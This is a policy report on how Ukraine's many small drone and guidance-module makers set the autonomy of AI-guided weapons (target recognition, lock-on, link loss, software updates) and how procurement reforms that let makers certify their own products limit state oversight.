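# Small firms, AI-guided weapons and the limits of state oversight in Ukraine and beyond

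## Background: what autonomy in a drone means and who can limit it

Drones have become a central weapon in Russia's war against Ukraine. Many are small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge, steered by a pilot over a radio link that the other side tries to jam. Ukrainian firms have responded to the jamming with terminal guidance, software that steers a drone to its target during the last part of the flight, usually after a pilot has marked the target. Other software also looks for the target itself. A weapon's autonomy level is how much of finding, choosing, following and striking a target it does without a person, and somebody has to decide how high that level may go.

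A state that buys from a few large contractors can write limits on a drone's autonomy into the contract, test the finished weapon against them and then maintain the same weapon for years. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes military institutions that developed around this sequence. He argues that they were not designed for a weapon that can suddenly do much more after a software update a week later. Mako is writing about Washington, but the problem is harder for Ukraine because it buys from hundreds of firms that revise their products within weeks. Ukrainian officials may learn of a limit only after a firm has changed it.

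Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when the full-scale invasion began in 2022 and more than 500 by 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, minister of defence until July 2026 (Livingstone 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*), gave those figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. He also counted 200 electronic warfare firms, up from two, and more than 100 makers of ground robots, up from none. These figures call for some caution because Fedorov was crediting the growth to his government's deregulation. The starting figure of seven is plausible, since a 2024 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, names six organisations that built military drones there before 2022. The figure of 500 is harder to interpret because it counts both workshops that assemble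 a few drones and firms that deliver thousands.

Many of these firms work on autonomy. More than 200 companies make drones with AI, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, and military units already use over 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike targets. The ministry wants such software on every drone at the front.

### Six settings

A drone's level of autonomy depends on at least six choices, and a different person may make each of them.

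1. Which kinds of target the software recognises. A recognition model finds the kinds of object that its developers trained it to find. For drones that strike more than 50 kilometres behind the front, the defence ministry has described a neural network that tells types of military equipment apart by their silhouettes and compares shape, surface and engine heat to weed out decoys, as Konyk (2026), in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, reported. What matters for civilians is the opposite kind of error. If nobody has taught a model the difference between an army lorry and a farmer's lorry, both are simply lorries to it.

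2. Who picks the individual target. A pilot can mark one vehicle on the screen, or the software can choose among all the objects it recognises. Models that developers train on the ministry's own combat footage support both, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*: they correct a drone's course after an operator has marked a target, and they let a drone detect targets independently inside a defined area. From the outside the two drones may look identical.

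3. How far and how long the drone may act after lock-on, the moment at which the software takes over following a marked target. Automatic recognition allows lock-on from up to two kilometres away, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. At 100 kilometres an hour a drone needs 72 seconds to cover that distance, which is time enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. Where the drone searches an area on its own, the corresponding limits are a boundary on a map and a clock.

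4. Whether anyone can call the strike off. The laws of war oblige an attacker to stop once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2026), a booklet for Ukrainian drone crews and their commanders, repeats this duty. To carry it out, a crew needs live video from the drone, a radio command that reaches it and software that still obeys the command after lock-on.

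5. What the drone does when it loses the radio link. It can carry on, fly home, shut down or destroy itself. The guidelines recommend that an autonomous system switch to a safe mode, such as returning to base. But finishing the job without a link is much of the point of terminal guidance, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense AI Center A1* lists it among the benefits of AI. The two positions may not formally collide. The guidelines define an autonomous system as one that can detect, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a drone whose pilot has marked the target arguably falls outside that definition.

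6. Who may change the software. It could be the firm that wrote it, a technician in a military unit, or only someone with the ministry's permission. The small, cheap onboard chips that CSIS describes are easy to update and retrain, and that is a large part of their military value. An update can add a new kind of target, lengthen the distance for lock-on or alter the response to jamming. Whoever controls the updates can therefore revise every other setting on this list.

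### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually reduces these choices to three phrases. With a human in the loop, a person picks or at least confirms the target and must approve every strike. With a human on the loop, the software picks the target and attacks unless a supervisor stops it, which requires a working radio link and abort command. With a human out of the loop, the software picks the target, and people exercise control only before launch, by setting the kinds of target, the area and the time.

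States have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The United States Department of Defense uses the term for a system that can choose and attack targets after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator (cited in Perrin de Brichambaut, 2025). Read literally, this definition also covers weapons with a human on the loop, because they can attack without the supervisor intervening.

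The phrases also describe a moment in a flight better than they describe a weapon. Suppose a pilot marks a tank, the software locks on to it from a kilometre away, and a jammer then cuts the link. There was a human in the loop, because a person approved the strike. But no one can stop the drone for the rest of the flight, much like an artillery shell, although its software is still interpreting images.

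Drones for targets far behind the front are a more difficult case. According to the ministry's explanation, as reported by Konyk, when the target is an air defence position, the AI identifies the launcher or radar, designates it automatically and sets up the dive. The account mentions no person confirming the choice, but it refers to lock-on to "designated" equipment, which suggests that planners had chosen the target, or at least its type, before take-off. Whether this counts as having a human in the loop depends on whether approving a mission is the same as approving a strike, which the phrase leaves unclear.

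Practitioners use the terms loosely too. An interviewee who had talked with units across the Ukrainian military told GZERO Media that all the units wanted humans in the loop because the technology still produced too many false positives. The interviewee explained that this meant a person has to be able to intervene and stop the drone, which is, strictly speaking, a human on the loop.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the machine. He supports this with an imagined scenario and gives no measurements of how drone crews behave. His objection applies more strongly when a pilot is shown a box around an object and has a few seconds to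 press "confirm" than when the pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it without any suggestion from the machine.

### Who could set the limits

This report uses "makers" for the firms that develop or produce drones, guidance modules or their software. (A guidance module is a small computer that adds terminal guidance to drones of different brands.) Makers write the code, so they are the first to choose most of the six settings. The state has also been giving them more of the paperwork. Under the reform that Fedorov announced, a maker approves its own technical specifications and takes full responsibility for their contents.

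Military units fly the drones and decide, within their orders, what to attack. They also influence the drones' design. CSIS found that company engineers work in workshops near the front or inside units and refine their systems based on what they see there. Some units also have their own research teams. A separate branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, writes doctrine for drone use.

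The General Staff, which plans operations for the armed forces, defines what they need. In 2024 it had a list of 12 priority fields of technology, and a maker's project had to fit one of them to qualify for support from Brave1, the government's defence technology programme. Brave1, which started in 2023, gives grants, arranges tests, runs an online market for military units and operates a data room where companies can train their models.

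The Ministry of Defence sets policy and handles codification, the registration of a product as an item of military supply. In March 2026 it opened the Defence AI Centre A1, which develops AI tools with military units and companies. The Defence Procurement Agency has carried out all procurement for the military, including food and fuel, since 1 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence City launch, record interceptor drone deliveries, and procurement reform*. A single buyer could in principle put the same clause on autonomy into every drone contract, but it would need a way to detect when an update broke that clause.

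Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which is responsible for overall AI policy, ruled out proposing any regulation of AI in defence in a white paper. A 2024 CSIS survey found that the defence ministry had not published a strategy on autonomous systems. CSIS listed the lack of rules as one reason the industry has moved so quickly.

### What Ukraine has promised

Ukraine's declared policy is that a human decides whether to strike. The Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* states this policy and adds that the potential consequences of an error determine how much autonomy a system gets. Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the Defence AI Centre, has also said that Ukraine is not pursuing fully autonomous combat systems.

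He was less categorical in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (June 2026). He called keeping a human in the loop the most effective approach and the one the centre is "currently pursuing", but said an automatic gun turret can operate autonomously if the enemy can only come from one direction and it is certain that no friendly troops are in the area. Where civilians may be present, he said, the challenge is to manage the risk. This position is defensible, but it treats the need for a human decision as a judgement about risk, which, unlike a prohibition, could change as software improves.

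It is unclear whether Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous drones. UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that the ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. These statements can both be true if the ban is in internal orders. Small Wars Journal describes a stricter ban, on any use of AI in the final stage of interception. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own promotion of terminal guidance, so UNITED24 Media's account of the ban is more likely to be right.

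One reported test would have violated either version. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told *New Scientist* that around the middle of 2024 ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no radio link and orders to attack whatever they found. Crews later sent other drones to look and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and a drone with no link leaves few records. If he is right, people in Ukraine were able to set every limit on a lethal weapon before launch and have no control over it afterwards, at a time when declared policy already leaned against this.

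Abroad, Ukraine has been frank about the dangers. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Ukraine named six risks to international peace and security:

- an arms race that could produce weapons operating without any human intervention;
- cyber-attacks that manipulate AI in military systems;
- so much reliance on AI that people lose control of critical military processes;
- hasty integration of underdeveloped AI into weapons, especially with flawed target identification, which could cause indiscriminate effects and more civilian casualties;
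- the lack of any multilateral framework to control the spread of such weapons;
- their use in disregard of the laws of war.

The warning about haste applies more to the way Ukraine buys drones than to the way most countries do. The submission lists the international declarations that Ukraine has signed or endorsed, but it mentions no domestic rule that would delay a weapon until its target identification was good enough.

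### Whether the ethical principles bind makers

The ministry says that keeping a human in charge is more than a stated principle, because Brave1 gives grants only to developers who comply with its requirements for the ethical use of AI. These requirements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover target identification, loss of the radio link or software updates, or whether anyone checks compliance after the money is paid.

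Even taken at face value, they are grant conditions, so they don't bind a maker that never applies. The grants are also small compared with sales. CSIS counted 299 Brave1 grants by September 2024, worth $6.5 million in total, or about $22,000 each. The government's budget for buying drones that year was $1.4 billion. These figures are two years old, but they suggest that a firm that risked losing only its grant, and not its sales, would have had little to fear.

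The Geneva Call booklet is the only detailed public text. Two of its four authors are lawyers at the command of the Unmanned Systems Forces, and the ministry's legal department advised them. The booklet calls for meaningful human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. It would keep autonomous systems out of densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity, and it recommends technical certification and a legal review before a system goes into combat. This comes close to a set of limits on autonomy, but the booklet is "recommended" reading for operators, commanders and other military personnel, and it does not address makers. Its launch checklist requires the operator to keep the final decision, but also lets a superior commander authorise a launch with points unconfirmed. The booklet notes that international law does not explicitly settle how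 to divide responsibility between operators, commanders and manufacturers.

Rules for makers may still come. The draft *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* from the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which runs to 2030, expects the defence ministry to produce legal, ethical and technical frameworks for autonomous weapons. The draft sets no numerical target for these frameworks. Its three targets for the defence ministry's AI work cover the number of projects, the number of trained specialists and the time between confirming a need and using the technology in the field. That time should fall below twelve weeks by 2028 and below eight by 2030.

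## Guidance modules made by small firms

Terminal guidance spread along the front because jamming kept cutting pilots off from their drones just before impact. A 2025 strike on Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, shows how the software deals with jamming. The journalist C. J. Chivers, who visited Ukrainian arms makers, test ranges and frontline units over 18 months, described the strike in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025).

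### One strike from marking to impact

A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses at the edge of the village. Another Ukrainian pilot had tried twice to hit the warehouses with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped him both times. Jammers flood the radio frequencies that carry the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. They are standard around the most valuable targets, so pilots often lose the video in the seconds when steering matters most. Hills and the curve of the Earth can also break the link by blocking the transmitter's line of sight when a drone dives towards the ground. Dmytro Vovchuk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian firm NORDA Dynamics, told Vector that soldiers blame most of their drone losses on lost video or electronic warfare, and that his firm developed its guidance software in response.

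A pilot with the call sign Lipa and his navigator, Bober, made the third attempt. They had a Bumblebee, a drone with its own guidance software from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa flew it until one of its cameras showed the eastern side of a particular building. Bober checked the picture and a digital map and agreed they had found the target. Up to this point, people had made every choice about what to attack.

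Once switched on, the simplest guidance software stores an image of the target, finds it in each new camera frame and steers the drone towards it. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), drones of this kind can stay locked on a moving object but cannot independently distinguish targets. The software can follow an ambulance or a tank, so the pilot has to tell them apart.

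The Bumblebee lost its connection on the way down. Its software kept correcting heading and speed without it, but the crew could no longer call off the strike. Video from another drone showed them the Bumblebee hitting an outside wall and exploding. It was unclear whether the blast had harmed any Russian soldiers, but Lipa expected the team to move.

Guidance for the last few hundred metres only helps a drone that gets that close to its target. In summer 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets and disrupted the link from launch. Some makers now offer a cruise mode for this, which holds the drone's course without the pilot. Long-range drones also have to fly without reliable satellite navigation. The ministry's account in Euromaidan Press (2026) describes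 software that compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, then takes over from manual guidance for the final approach.

### What two makers leave to the pilot

NORDA Dynamics sells guidance systems for drones built by others. In September 2024 it had eight full-time staff and had sold 10,000 software licences, according to Odessa Journal. By the end of 2025 it had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules, Chivers reported.

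He watched Underdog chase a car in western Ukraine. The test pilot moved a cursor over the car, checked a close-up in a small window and approved what NORDA calls "pixel lock". The pilot then lifted his hands from the controls, and the drone dived at the moving car. Just before impact he took back control and steered away. For half an hour the driver could not get away from the drone. When the pilot turned it towards the van he was sitting in, the option to lock on to the van briefly appeared.

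In this test, at least, the software did not rule out its own pilot's van as a target, so any restriction to military targets had to come from the pilot. He also picked the individual target and could call off the attack while the link held. NORDA's engineers had decided how far the drone may fly after lock-on and that it carries on if the link fails.

They have also extended the modules' range through software updates. Early modules could attack from 400 metres away, while the fifth version of the software, in summer 2025, could do so from 2,000. At five times the distance, a vehicle fills one twenty-fifth of the area in the same camera's picture, and enlarging the picture can't add detail the camera didn't record. A pilot who uses the full range may therefore find it much harder to tell an army lorry from a farmer's.

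Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who previously ran a pet-camera company, founded The Fourth Law in 2023. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the firm's TFL-1 module takes control for the last 500 metres and strikes a target that the operator has selected. The firm's own drone, at its top speed of 80 kilometres an hour, covers that distance in about 22 seconds. The module also has a cruise mode for jamming earlier in the flight. Arms Monitor does not explain in its profile whether a pilot who still has a link can stop the drone after lock-on.

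TFL-1 has modes for manual tracking, AI targeting and targeting with a neural network tuned for armoured targets, as UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports. The pilot may choose the armour mode, but the firm's engineers decided what its network was trained to detect.

A second product, TFL-2, is for drones that drop bombs and return. The operator designates the target and starts the attack. The module then calculates when to release the bomb, flies the drone clear and returns control. The Geneva Call booklet for drone crews calls for human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack, but TFL-2's operator controls only when the attack starts, not when the bomb falls. That is probably harmless if the bomb falls within a few seconds, but less so if someone walks into the target area during a longer approach.

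The Fourth Law has published a roadmap with five levels. The first two are terminal guidance and bombing. The third, "autonomous search and destroy", would take the choice of target away from the pilot. The last two are navigation without GPS and automatic take-off and landing. The company expects AI to reduce operators' workload over the next two to three years without replacing them. It told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI may carry out certain standardised missions independently over five to ten years.

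### When the module and the drone come from different firms

A firm that builds a whole drone can test the software and the aircraft together, but modules split that work between firms. CSIS found Ukrainian firms writing guidance software that fits small quadcopters, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground robots. The Fourth Law supplies modules and software licences to government customers and drone producers, and its module works on drones from more than a dozen manufacturers. NORDA's partners include the drone makers DARTS and Shturm, according to ITKeyMedia.

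A drone maker that installs one of these modules also adopts the module maker's choices about lock-on distance and how to handle a lost link, and may not be able to inspect those choices. CSIS reports that developers encrypt the onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it from a captured drone. The same encryption would normally prevent the drone's maker and the unit that flies it from reading the software.

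Units can also add guidance to a drone without involving its maker. NORDA designed Underdog as an add-on for other firms' weapons and supplied it to drone teams at the front. If a unit's technicians fit it to a purely manual drone, the drone becomes more autonomous after it has left the factory. Any promise the maker gave the state about human control applied only to the manual version.

Much of the decision therefore ends up with the module's maker. One update from a firm the size of NORDA can change the behaviour of tens of thousands of drones of different brands. This helps a state that wants to set limits, because it would probably have to supervise far fewer module makers than drone makers. But it would have to write rules for the module as well as the drone, and know which modules are on which drones.

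DroneXL (2026) reported in July that The Fourth Law's module is now part of the Kolibri, a certified drone in the state's catalogue from one of Ukraine's largest producers. The state can examine such a module and drone together as one weapon. NORDA plans to integrate Underdog with the American company Palladyne AI's software for coordinating groups of drones, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy*. If that software assigned targets within the group, responsibility for a wrong strike could lie with either software firm, the drone's maker or the unit.

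### How autonomous the fielded drones are

In late 2024 a senior Ukrainian official said that dozens of domestic AI systems were guiding drones to targets, although only a small part of the fleet used them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. CSIS reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. CSIS concluded that full autonomy did not yet exist on the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to strike. It drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, who may have had reasons not to mention exceptions.

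The Institute for the Study of War judged that, as of June 2025, neither side was using AI drones at scale. It also noted reports of a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets and can strike without an operator's authorisation. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day in test configurations. Fedorov announced a Ukrainian "mother drone" that carried two smaller drones and could use them to find and strike targets autonomously. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous either system really was.

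Chivers reported at the end of 2025 that drones with autonomous features were in daily combat use, but that fully human-controlled drones were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. He wrote that no publicly known drone automated every step of a combat mission. A drone that chose its own victim would not meet that description if a pilot had handled the take-off. Chivers also found that some weapons could already identify targets on their own at the end of a flight. The Ukrainian company X-Drone had trained software to search for a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot.

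Adoption grew quickly in 2026. According to Trench Art, small quadcopters had received AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and medium-range fixed-wing drones followed. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, which also gives the results of a test of seven firms' guidance, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. The ministry gave no starting number, so the increase doesn't show how many strikes there were. It also counted only successes, so the figure doesn't cover misses or wrong targets.

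According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, Brave1 Market offered 46 AI products in August, while units already use more than 70 AI systems. If "products" and "systems" mean the same thing, at least two dozen of the systems in use are not offered there. Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most frontline drones would have guidance within six to nine months. Eleven months later, the ministry still presented AI on every drone as a goal and did not state its progress.

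#### Weapons that select their own targets

Ukraine's policy that a human decides on every strike is hard to verify for the Hornet, a drone from the firm Perennial Autonomy with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Janes describes the Hornet's optical system as built for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, but a person may still have confirmed each target. DroneXL found that Ukraine leaves the choice of target in deep strikes to people because the drones spend hours over civilian areas. Confirming a target in flight at such distances requires a video link that survives jamming, and without one a person has to make the decision before launch.

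The evidence against Russia is more specific. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, Kramer reported for The New York Times in *Um drone matou três ucranianos. Ele era guiado inteiramente por IA* (2026). Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this attack and several others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

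These reports all trace back to one newspaper investigation, and Ukraine is a party to the war. It is also easier to tell from wreckage what software could do than what it did on a particular flight. Even so, the finding fits 2025 reports of a Russian drone with the same ability. Russia has probably used in combat weapons that select their own targets. Ukraine has the technology, but the evidence that it has let drones choose human targets is much weaker and rests mainly on Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test near Bakhmut.

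### Interceptors

Interceptors, which are drones that hunt other drones, raise fewer objections because nobody is aboard the target. An interceptor can still hurt people if it mistakes a friendly crewed aircraft for an enemy drone or brings wreckage down on a street. The argument for speed is also stronger. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* explains that an attacker can send more targets a minute than a human operator can deal with. In the arrangement it describes, a person selects the target and authorises the attack, and the software flies the interception.

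The Fourth Law's module for interceptors originally found Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, in thermal images and outlined them in green. The pilot steered and decided when to attack. The firm claimed a recognition accuracy of about 80%. It also planned to add autonomous guidance and "an automatic strike-decision mechanism", according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*. That mechanism would appear to break the ministry's reported rule that a person must verify an interceptor's target.

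The rule may come under pressure. Dozens of companies are working on terminal guidance for interceptors, a Brave1 priority for 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*. Defence Industry Europe reports that the ministry is already scaling up autonomous interceptors after combat tests in the Kharkiv region. Azhnyuk has said that detecting and tracking a Shahed is easier than controlling an interceptor at high speed in thin, turbulent air. If he is right, the requirement for a person will be mostly a matter of policy once firms have solved flight control.

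### How guidance fails

The software can lose its target. CSIS heard that it has trouble in harsh weather and with fast or camouflaged targets. The Institute for the Study of War reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". He said it had difficulty following moving targets and that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Two months earlier, CSIS had put the average recognition distance in combat at one kilometre. The two figures may refer to different drones, or firms may have given CSIS their better results. Soldiers who worked with AI-enhanced weapons told Chivers that the weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

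It can also follow the wrong object. Combat footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. As far as the footage shows, the error harmed nobody, but on a busy road the nearest similar object could be a civilian car. NORDA's demonstration did not face this problem because it used one slow car in daylight, with no traffic.

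Misclassification affects software that recognises kinds of target, and it is the problem with the least public evidence. The ministry's Avengers system detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video streams. Neither this figure nor The Fourth Law's 80% measures how often software mistakes something harmless for a target, the error that endangers civilians. CSIS notes that recognition models also need constant new data to stay accurate, because Russia keeps adapting its decoys and camouflage.

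A drone can also hit something else on the way to its target. The one in Zaporizhzhia was heading for the petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and its debris killed the three civilians.

Failures like these are hard to count because makers publish videos of hits, and a drone that has lost its link sends back no video.

### Accurate strikes on the wrong target

Makers argue that guidance makes strikes much more accurate. The Fourth Law claims that its TFL-1 module adds 10–20% to the price of a drone and makes missions two to four times as likely to succeed. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Kirichenko (2025) reports a rise from 30–50% to around 80%. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten launches in one frontline unit's trials of TFL-1 all hit.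 Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose brigade has used the module since March 2025, told dev.ua that it "really works".

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Estimates of how often drones hit without guidance vary, and ten launches is a small sample. A module that hits only 74% of the time would still hit ten out of ten in about one in 20 such trials. A "hit" can also be defined loosely. CSIS was told that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point.

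Better guidance can protect civilians, because fewer drones crash with their explosives in unintended places. However, these hit rates measure whether a drone reached the target the pilot marked, which may have been the wrong one. Suppose a crew picks the wrong target in five launches out of 100. If 20% of its drones hit, it will strike one wrong target per 100 launches. If guidance raises the hit rate to 80%, it will strike four. The share of hits that are on wrong targets stays at one in 20, but the number of such hits quadruples unless the crew launches fewer drones. Ukraine could launch fewer drones for the same effect, but the tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes suggests that it is using guidance to hit more targets.

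Guidance modules also allow people with little experience to mark targets. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The software replaces much of the skill of flying, but telling a military vehicle from a civilian one in a poor video image is a separate skill that a short course may not teach.

Recognition software might help pilots avoid choosing the wrong target. Fatigue does not affect it, and CSIS says it can identify targets despite decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. A module could, for example, warn a pilot who had marked a bus. Peter Asaro, the vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, believes that even reliable recognition would not justify letting drones select targets autonomously, which he told Chivers is "a moral line that should not be crossed".

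## How Ukraine admits new drones: makers' certificates, combat trials and a common test

The Ukrainian state has its best chance to stop a guidance module that misidentifies farm lorries as army lorries before it buys the module. A new drone or module can take three routes to state purchase. The defence ministry can codify it (register it for military supply) based on the maker's own documents. It can buy a small number and let units try them in battle. Or it can fly competing products against the same kind of target and recommend the ones that hit. One product may go through all three routes.

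The government built these routes for speed. Yuliia Svyrydenko, then prime minister, argued that innovations were going out of date during lengthy procedures before central purchasing had begun (Ukrinform, *Ukraine eases procurement rules for testing innovative weapons in combat*). Fedorov, then defence minister, made the broader claim that victory goes to those who introduce new technologies faster (UNN, *Ukraine launches new procurement model for defense innovations*). The argument is strong for guidance software, because Russian units keep changing their jamming and decoys. A module that waits half a year for approval may be useless when it arrives, and soldiers have to fight without it in the meantime.

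### Codification on the maker's documents

Codification gives a product a NATO stock number and leads to a place in the military's equipment tables. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples*, a guide for makers, describes the older procedure. The maker designed the product, wrote its technical specifications (what it can do and under what conditions), drew up a test programme and ran the tests. It then sent the ministry five documents, including a test report with a protocol for each declared characteristic. A military representative, the ministry's inspector for arms makers, checked the design documents and approved the specifications. A commission compared the test results with the declared characteristics and advised whether to codify the product.

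So makers did most of the testing even then. The commission checked whether a drone performed as its maker claimed. The guide does not require evidence of how a drone tells targets apart or what it does after losing its radio link.

When it announced the reform, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine explained that it had evaluated a product only if a state customer had confirmed a need for it, so even a good drone went no further without a formal request.

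The Cabinet removed this condition on 2 March 2026 and let makers approve their own technical specifications. Makers must still enter the specifications in a central register and a database, and the state uses them solely to guide its purchases, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026), a summary of the amendments by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. For "tactical-level" drones and electronic warfare equipment, the kind that frontline units use, a quality certificate from the maker now replaces state quality assurance.

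A more cautious version of the same reform applies to ammunition, whose makers may skip demonstration trials only if state representatives took part in earlier trials and approved the programme and methods. Sayenko Kharenko describes no such condition for drones.

The March reform was one of several. The government had already changed the codification of tactical drones in December 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *For the attention of manufacturers of weapons and military equipment*. In February 2025 the Cabinet first allowed buyers to accept drones without a state representative if the contractor supplied a certificate, according to UNN's *The government has allowed the acceptance of UAVs and electronic warfare equipment*. On 25 November 2026 Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi announced a further simplification, DSnews reported. The ministry now has ten working days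 to codify a domestic tactical drone based on the maker's documents, and neither the General Staff nor any command has to state a need for it first.

The November rules set two procedures for jammers and other electronic warfare equipment, according to Компьютерное Обозрение, a Ukrainian IT magazine. If a joint trial with government bodies has confirmed the equipment's characteristics, the ministry codifies it based on the record of that trial, and officials may not check the results again. Without a joint trial, the maker submits its factory test records and is responsible for their accuracy, and the equipment must meet requirements set by the ministry and the General Staff. The magazine's account of the drone rules mentions neither a joint trial nor those requirements, although a drone's mistakes are more dangerous.

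The ministry is codifying more models of weapons and equipment. At one point in 2026 it had codified 1,000 since January, including more than 300 drones, compared with 659 models in the same period of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *1,000 pieces of military equipment, including more than 300 UAVs* (2026). The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Міноборони кодифікувало понад 1 500 нових зразків ОВТ з початку 2026 року* (2026) puts the total for the first eight months at 1,526. That is about nine models every working day. Part of the rise may reflect the growing number of makers, but at that pace officials can't review many test programmes critically.

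Dropping the confirmation of need removed a chance to refuse a drone, though it looks like the least harmful part of the reform because it removed a delay and no test. In principle, an official who thought Ukraine should not have a drone that picks its own targets could have declined to confirm a need for one. Now the maker can get such a drone codified without anyone in the state having said they want it, and the state's only remaining option is not to buy it.

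### What "full responsibility" covers

The ministry's announcement makes the maker fully responsible for the content of its specifications and the quality of its drones. The contractor issues a certificate for each item it delivers, which guarantees the characteristics, quality, safety and technical condition that the maker has declared, based on the maker's own tests.

The guarantee therefore covers only what the maker declares. Suppose a drone's specifications give its range, payload and lock-on distance but not how often its software mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. A drone that makes this mistake one time in ten would still conform fully to its certificate, and a buyer could not call it defective.

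The word "safety" may well refer to handling, in which case it does not fill the gap. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's templates for makers include a safety certificate for initiation devices, the parts that set off an explosive charge, but no equivalent for guidance software.

The penalties for a false certificate are unclear. Neither the ministry's announcement nor Sayenko Kharenko's summary mentions a fine, a ban on further sales or an authority that would investigate. The only consequence stated in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Government eases procurement rules for domestic drones, EW systems*, which covers the 2025 change, is that the contractor is responsible for the accuracy of what it has written. This seems to be ordinary contractual liability, under which the buyer can refuse the goods or claim a replacement or money. If so, the Defence Procurement Agency would enforce most central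 contracts.

The Defence Procurement Agency would first have to find the fault. By its own count in *How a drone manufacturer supplies their product to the Ukrainian Armed Forces* (2025), it had delivered 984,009 drones since 2022, far too many to inspect one by one. Crews will notice a weak battery or a bad motor and may complain. Poor target recognition is harder to notice because the drone destroys itself and most of the evidence.

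The certificate rule covers components as well as whole drones, so a guidance module may have its own certificate. If a unit's technicians fit the module to another firm's drone, neither the module's certificate nor the drone's necessarily covers the combination.

If a software fault at a firm as small as NORDA Dynamics caused a series of wrongful strikes, the claims could easily exceed everything the firm owned. The people harmed would also have no contract with the firm.

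The certificate still gives the agency a signed statement to use against a supplier that has lied about range or payload, and a firm that depends on repeat orders has reason to keep its statements true. But for the settings that determine how much a drone does without a person, "full responsibility" mostly means that the maker is responsible for whatever it chose to write down.

### When the software changes

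A quality certificate applies to a delivered item, so new drones with new software come with new certificates. The published accounts of the rule do not mention a certificate for a software update that a unit installs on drones it already has.

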